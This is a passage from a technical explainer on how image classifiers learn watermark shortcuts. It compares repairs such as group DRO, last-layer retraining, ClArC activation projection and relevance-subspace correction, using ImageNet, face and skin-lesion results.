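On ImageNet, the evidence for amplification is weak. Texture and background augmentation each raised the Carton Gap from +30 to +36, a net three pictures out of 50. Retraining the last layer in the ordinary way had moved it by five pictures, from +40 to +30. Background augmentation slightly reduced the IN-W Gap. Watermark augmentation increased the background gap from 5.19 to 5.34 points, or about six images in a test set of roughly 4,000. Li and colleagues explain that repainting an image keeps the outlines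 of the characters, and that a watermark across the box remains when the background changes. This is a good reason to expect such repairs to leave the watermark shortcut intact, but it is less clear why they would strengthen it. The clearest deterioration came from EIIL, a method that infers groups, whose IN-W Gap widened from −25.4 to −33.5. However, its ordinary accuracy also fell by almost five points, so the network had become worse in general. Its Carton Gap shrank.

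### When almost no images break the link

Most of these successes come from datasets with dozens or hundreds of images in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the methods with far fewer. In one task, a network had to tell smiling faces from others, and every picture had a watermark in the lower right corner whose opacity went with the label. In the two-sided version, the mark was strong on 98% of smiling faces and faint on 98% of the rest. In the one-sided version, it was strong on 2% of smiling faces and on half of the rest. With 800 training and 200 validation images, the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. Accuracy on a large balanced test set was (in per cent):

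| Repair | Two-sided: average of groups | Two-sided: worst group | One-sided: average of groups | One-sided: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 7.3 | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| Last layer only | 57.5 | 34.1 | 58.2 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 56.3 | 4.8 | 64.0 | 42.7 |
| Generated images | 79.6 | 51.2 | 86.6 | 84.4 |

The comparison puts the first two methods at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on 32 of the original training images, which most of their networks already classified perfectly, so there was little loss left to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out images for this reason. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to the finished, biased network instead of using it to train a new one.

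The method in the last row, counterfactual knowledge distillation, is a more flexible form of stamping. A generative model edits each picture until the classifier changes its answer. If the edit changed only the watermark, a teacher gives the edited picture its original label, and the picture is added to the training data. This adds images to the small groups without requiring group labels. But the teacher in this experiment was a second network trained on balanced data, and a developer with this problem would not have such data. A person would have to judge about 4,000 edited pictures instead.

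When nobody has labelled the mark, the developer also has to find the groups. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to cluster heatmaps and sorted the clusters by hand. In the two-sided version, this put 30 non-smiling faces in the group with a strong mark, but only 20% of them belonged there. In the one-sided version, they could not get usable groups. Surprisingly, group DRO did better with the wrong groups than with the right ones (59.6% against 56.3% on average). They attribute this to the validation set. With two images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice between versions of a network is close to random. Collecting even 50 more images of the rare groups would probably help more than switching to another method.

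Combining repairs may also help. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) trained networks on digits whose writing style was correlated with the label, then tested them on digits with the correlation reversed. One of the two best repairs rebalanced the data and forced the network to represent the two features separately. It performed about 10% better than ordinary training.

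### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Group DRO and last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy by between 2 and 5 points in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, while watermark augmentation lowered it by less than a tenth of a point on ImageNet. The difference comes largely from the test data. Kirichenko and colleagues' averages for Waterbirds and CelebA weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer, so a network that stops using it loses some correct answers. None of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set has a watermark, so ignoring watermarks doesn't reduce accuracy there.

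The reported drop in average accuracy also depends on the baseline. Sagawa and colleagues describe a drop of 1 to 3 points for group DRO with early stopping, compared with ordinary training stopped equally early. Compared with ordinary training under the usual settings, the drop on Waterbirds is 4.1 points.

Some losses of accuracy are real damage. When Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to simple artificial pictures of squares, the network became more accurate on rare groups partly by misclassifying pictures from common groups that it had previously classified correctly. On UrbanCars, subsampling with labels for both cues left about 80 training images and cut accuracy on images like the training set from 97.6% to 71.1%. A developer can tell such damage from the harmless loss of a shortcut by comparing the old and new classifiers on unmarked images of each class, where neither can rely on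 the mark. If the repaired classifier recognises fewer unmarked cars than the old one, it has lost some of its ability to recognise cars.

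## Repairing a model that is already trained

A developer who downloads a trained network often cannot retrain it, because the training images are unavailable or retraining would take too much computation. The developer can instead find how one of the network's hidden layers represents the watermark and cancel that part of the representation. This takes little computation, but it can also remove information needed for classification, since hidden layers rarely represent a watermark separately from other features.

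### A direction for the watermark

For each image, a hidden layer outputs a list of numbers called activations, which we can treat as a point in space. If the network detects the watermark, the points for marked images tend to lie on one side of the points for unmarked ones. To find that side, the developer runs both kinds of image through the network up to the chosen layer and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of points. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its list of weights, scaled to length 1, gives the watermark's direction $v$, also called a concept activation vector. Anders and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets.

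The two sets should differ only in the mark. In the earlier collection of 1,000 horses and 1,000 cars, horses make up 91% of the tagged images but only 45% of the untagged ones. Suppose a tag shifts an image's activations by (2, 0), and the average horse differs from the average car by (0, 4). The average tagged image then differs from the average untagged one by (2, 1.84), so a direction based on these averages points almost as much towards "horse" as towards the tag. Removing that direction would shrink the distance between the average horse and the average car by 26%. Taking both sets from the same class, as Anders and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

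### Two forms of Class Artifact Compensation

Anders and colleagues call their repair Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The projective form, P-ClArC, changes an image's activations $a$ to

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average of the activations of unmarked images. The first term removes everything along the watermark's direction, and the second puts the clean average in its place. Suppose a marked image has activations (5, 2), the watermark's direction is (1, 0) and the clean average is (1, 3). The result is (1, 2). The 5 becomes 1, while the 2 stays the same because it is at right angles to the watermark's direction.

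If the next layer computes a weighted sum, the developer can build the edit into that layer's weights, so the network runs as fast as before. In this example, with weights (2, 1), the edit lowers the score from 12 to 4. Changing the weights to (0, 1) and adding a constant of 2 gives the same score from the unedited values (5, 2).

P-ClArC makes the later layers process every image as if it were unmarked. Suppose a horse classifier gives the tag its correct weight as evidence, adding 2.30 to the "horse" logit when a tag is present and subtracting 0.20 when it is absent. After the edit, it subtracts 0.20 for every image. A tag no longer causes a car to be classified as a horse, but the logit for an untagged horse is no higher than before. Anders and colleagues note that $z$ can instead be the average of all images in the affected class, marked and unmarked. If a fifth of the horses were tagged,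 this would add 0.30 to the logit for every image.

The augmentative form, A-ClArC, uses the same formula, but with $z$ as the average of the marked images. During brief further training, it applies the formula at random to images of all classes. If the marked average is (6, 4), a clean image at (1, 2) moves to (6, 2). The layers up to the chosen one stay fixed, and the later ones learn not to associate the watermark's signal with any particular class. This has the same effect as stamping the mark on training images, but also works for features that are hard to paste into a picture, such as the mannequin heads in ImageNet's "stole" class.

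### Results on digits and ImageNet

Anders and colleagues first tried training the networks further on images with the mark added to the pixels. In their experiment with coloured digits, they coloured a fifth of the images in every class for this training. All the networks then came close to their usual 99% accuracy, even when every test image was coloured.

For ImageNet, they trained VGG16 for ten more epochs on 100 classes, adding one suspect feature at a time to images of every class. A comparison network had the same extra training on unaltered images. When every validation image carried the Chinese characters from the carton pictures, the repaired network was clearly more accurate than the comparison network. With the outlines of jigsaw pieces, accuracy recovered from near collapse to about 50%. Accuracy improved slightly with the mannequin's head, very slightly at best with the garbage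 truck watermark, and not at all with the small Alibaba mark. These three features had done little harm before the repair. Accuracy on ordinary validation images did not visibly fall in any of these tests.

The researchers then applied both forms of ClArC to the activations. They also marked the test images by mixing the direction $v$ into their activations instead of editing the pixels. For the class "stole", the marking lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the average score of "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53, on a scale where each image's largest score is 1. P-ClArC brought the two scores to 0.87 and 0.11.

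This recovery is weak evidence that the repair works on real mannequin heads, because P-ClArC would remove any added multiple of $v$ even if $v$ were a meaningless direction. Anders and colleagues acknowledge this, and they used heatmaps to check what their directions represented. For "ocarina", a small wind instrument, the heatmaps showed that A-ClArC had not fully removed the network's reliance on the coloured pattern it was meant to unlearn.

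The best layer to edit depended on the feature. Jigsaw outlines, which look much the same in every picture, were easiest to unlearn at the input, while mannequin heads, which vary in position and pose, were easiest to unlearn at layer 10. In photographs of skin lesions, coloured sticking plasters appeared only next to harmless moles, and the researchers tried to stop the network from relying on the plasters. At layer 4, the direction used to represent the plasters also responded to some of the moles, and the edit made the network rely less on the moles. At layer 10, the direction matched the plasters much more precisely, and the network relied more on the moles after the edit.

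### Leaving out features that respond to the mark

A developer who uses a network as a fixed feature extractor has to train a new last layer anyway, and can leave out the features that respond most to watermarks. Bykov and colleagues tried this with DenseNet-161, a network pretrained on ImageNet. They ranked its features by their response to random Chinese characters, using the same measure as for the class outputs. They then trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object, leaving out more and more of the top-ranked features.

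Leaving out 0.5% of the features (about 11 of the 2,208 at that layer of DenseNet-161) markedly reduced the new outputs' response to Chinese characters. Leaving out up to 10% (about 221) had no significant effect on accuracy, probably because the remaining features carried much of the same information about the objects.

Ranking features one at a time can miss a signal spread over many of them. If the watermark shifts each of 100 independent features by a tenth of the feature's standard deviation, each feature alone has an AUC of only 0.53 for detecting the mark, but their sum has an AUC of 0.76. The new last layer could still use that sum. A developer would also have to count how many wrong predictions the repair prevents.

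### Subtracting the watermark's share of a score

In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) correct only the score for "carton", without changing the network's weights. Their method divides a hidden layer into subspaces, each a group of directions at right angles to those of the other groups. It chooses the groups to capture distinct patterns that contribute strongly to the class score, without needing labels for which images have a watermark.

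The contribution of subspace $k$ is

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the subspace's directions, and $c$ lists each activation's LRP relevance divided by the activation itself. Take the earlier example in which activations of 2 and 1 contributed 6 and 4 to a score of 10, so $c = (3, 4)$. If each activation forms its own subspace, the contributions are again 6 and 4. A person looks at heatmaps of the subspaces, decides which one represents the watermark, and subtracts its excess contribution from the class score:

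$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) - \max\big(0,\; R_k(x) - \bar R_k\big)$$

Here $\bar R_k$ is the subspace's average contribution over training images of the class. If the first subspace represents the watermark and contributes 2 on average, the excess is 4 and the score falls from 10 to 6. Chormai and colleagues subtract only the excess because the watermark's subspace also contains some legitimate evidence. Watermarked cartons in the training images raise the average, so part of the watermark's effect can remain.

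When one layer of VGG16 was divided into four subspaces, one of them clearly captured the Chinese characters on cartons. Its contribution distinguished cartons with the characters from those without them with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best SpRAy cluster.

The test of the repair used validation images of cartons and of four classes that VGG16 often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding a Chinese watermark to a quarter of the images that did not show cartons lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Correcting the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8. If the test used all 50 validation images of each class, these gains amount to 9 and 12 images, so the difference between the two repairs is small. The correction is also narrower than retraining. It can stop the network from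 classifying a watermarked crate as a carton, but it can't correct any effect of the watermark on the scores for "monitor" or "broom".

### What else the edit removes

All these repairs can remove useful information along with the watermark. The direction for Chinese characters may also respond to other writing, and the network needs writing to recognise a book jacket or a website. Shapes that often appear with the mark can cause the same problem. Anders and colleagues tried to remove the rounded corners of some "stole" pictures, all of which showed the same person in the same blue stole. The edit reduced the network's reliance on the corners when applied at layer 4, but at layer 10 it mainly reduced reliance on the stole itself.

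Their clearest example of lost accuracy is a network that classified faces as male or female with 94% accuracy and treated shirt collars as a sign of a man. The researchers had to find the collar's direction from photographs of men, because few of the women wore collars. The direction also picked up uncovered ears, which often appeared with collars. On pictures of women in collars, the edit did not reliably reduce the collar's influence. The edit corrected a higher percentage of the network's wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones, but accuracy still fell because there were far more right answers. For example, if the network gets 940 of 1,000 faces right, correcting 20% of its wrong answers adds 12 right answers, while spoiling 5% of its right answers removes 47.

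How the direction is calculated also matters. Suppose a watermark adds 2 to the first activation only, while a bright picture raises both activations equally. A good linear classifier for the watermark subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel out the brightness, so its weights point along (1, −1). Removing that direction changes the watermark's shift from (2, 0) to (1, 1), which leaves much of it in place. The difference between the average activations of marked and unmarked images is (2, 0), and removing that direction removes the whole shift.

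Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured how much this matters in a ResNet-18. They added a green box to computer-generated pictures of birds and artificial reflections to photographs of skin, then compared each calculated direction with the actual change in the activations. They used cosine similarity $c$, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Projection leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the shift's length, which gives the percentages in this table:

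| Direction calculated from | Birds: similarity | Birds: shift left | Skin: similarity | Skin: shift left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear classifier | 0.101 | 99% | 0.343 | 94% |
| Average activations | 0.824 | 57% | 0.617 | 79% |

These percentages do not measure how much of the artifact's effect on the prediction would remain, because the later layers may ignore some of what is left. They do show that a classifier can detect a mark well even when its weights are poorly suited to removing it.

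### Removal and damage in SwordBench

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared 16 ways of calculating a direction in SwordBench (2026). They trained small classifiers on the outputs of DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, removed a direction from those outputs, and measured collateral damage, the loss of accuracy on images that lacked the feature to begin with. For watermarks, they also measured the share of the lost accuracy that the edit failed to recover:

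$$\text{Share left} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{marked, edited}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{marked}}}$$

Their version of ImageNet-W has ten classes and uses English words instead of Chinese characters. The researchers made the classifiers sensitive to these words by adding the correct class name to each training image. They then wrote "husky" on pictures of cats and "church" on pictures of goldfish. Accuracy fell by 42 and 24 points with CLIP and by 16 and 12 points with SigLIP, but did not fall with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. These results come from planted words that name a wrong class, so a natural mark such as the one on cartons may have a different effect.

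Here are some of the results for the two ways of calculating a direction:

| Test | SVM weights | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, DINOv2: collateral damage (points) | 0.02 | 15.3 |
| Faces, CLIP: collateral damage (points) | 0.20 | 17.6 |
| Skin lesions, DINOv2: collateral damage (points) | 1.55 | 9.02 |
| "Husky" on cats, SigLIP: collateral damage (points) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Husky" on cats, SigLIP: share left | 39% | 11% |
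| "Church" on goldfish, SigLIP: collateral damage (points) | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| "Church" on goldfish, SigLIP: share left | 69% | 19% |

The SVM weights did much less damage on faces but removed less of the watermark's effect. This fits the measurements by Bareeva and colleagues, because a direction that misses much of a feature may also miss the useful information that goes with it. Low collateral damage alone doesn't make a repair good, since an edit that changes nothing does no damage. The benchmark has no pairs of faces with and without a feature, so it can't be used to measure how much of the feature's effect the SVM edit removed on faces.

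The task partly explains the heavy damage on faces. The classifiers had to tell men from women while the researchers removed other attributes one at a time, and nearly all the faces with moustaches were men's. For watermarks, the researchers calculated the direction from up to 500 pairs of pictures, drawn from all ten classes. Each pair showed the same picture with and without the word, so little else differed between the two sets. A developer who can stamp the suspect mark on clean pictures can make such pairs too. With the difference of averages, 50 to 100 images of each kind were enough for a stable watermark direction.

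SwordBench sets the activation along the direction to zero instead of to the clean average, so it may overstate the damage that P-ClArC would do. In the earlier example, the activations (5, 2) would become (0, 2) instead of (1, 2), and the later layers might never have received a zero there.

Removing one direction may also leave other traces of the watermark. An older method repeats the projection until no linear classifier can detect the feature. Zaigrajew and colleagues left this method out of their comparison, partly because each extra round can remove unrelated information.

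### Correcting only the images that need it

Most images in use may have no watermark, and applying P-ClArC to them can only do harm. Bareeva and colleagues therefore apply it only when, for example, a detector finds the mark or the network predicts a class associated with it. Their example is a horse classifier that relies on hurdles. The direction for hurdles may also contain information about stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras, so P-ClArC should not be applied when the network predicts "zebra".

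Suppose an edit lowers accuracy on unmarked images by 3 points. If the edit is applied only when a detector finds a watermark, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of unmarked images, which are no harder than the rest, the loss falls to $0.02 \times 3 = 0.06$ points. On the bird pictures and skin photographs, Bareeva and colleagues found that conditional correction greatly reduced the damage while keeping reliance on the artifacts low.

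The repair then depends on how well its condition picks out the images that need correcting. If the detector misses a faint watermark, the network responds to it as before. Correcting only images that the network labels "carton" needs no detector, but it misses images that the watermark pushes into another class. Either way, a corrected image has to go through the later layers a second time.

### Choosing between editing and retraining

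If the developer has labelled images and can stamp the watermark on them realistically, retraining the last layer is usually the better first choice. It did slightly better than subtracting the watermark's contribution in the carton test, and it barely reduced the ordinary accuracy of Li and colleagues' network. The new layer can also learn to use other features in place of the watermark. Anders and colleagues do not expect P-ClArC to improve performance on new kinds of images, because it does not let the network learn such replacements.

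An edit makes more sense when the task has no labelled images, when the network's owner needs a quick temporary fix, or when nobody can paste the feature convincingly into other pictures. It may also be worth trying when very few images break the link between mark and label. Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and a related method, RR-ClArC, which trains the network further with a penalty for responding to the mark's direction. With scarce data, explanation-based methods, including these two, generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. Both P-ClArC and RR-ClArC require knowing which images have the mark.

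Some faults call for retraining more of the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier layers mostly help encode a spurious feature, while later layers mostly lose information about the core feature, and that neither effect comes from a single layer. Editing one layer can block the watermark's signal but can't restore information about the box that the network has lost or never learned.

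After an edit, the developer should repeat the paired test, adding the mark to the pixels rather than the activations. The test should also include unmarked images of the affected class and of classes that depend on similar content, such as book jackets and websites for a text watermark. If accuracy on these images falls by more than the developer can accept, the developer should either restrict the edit to images in which a detector finds the mark or retrain the model.
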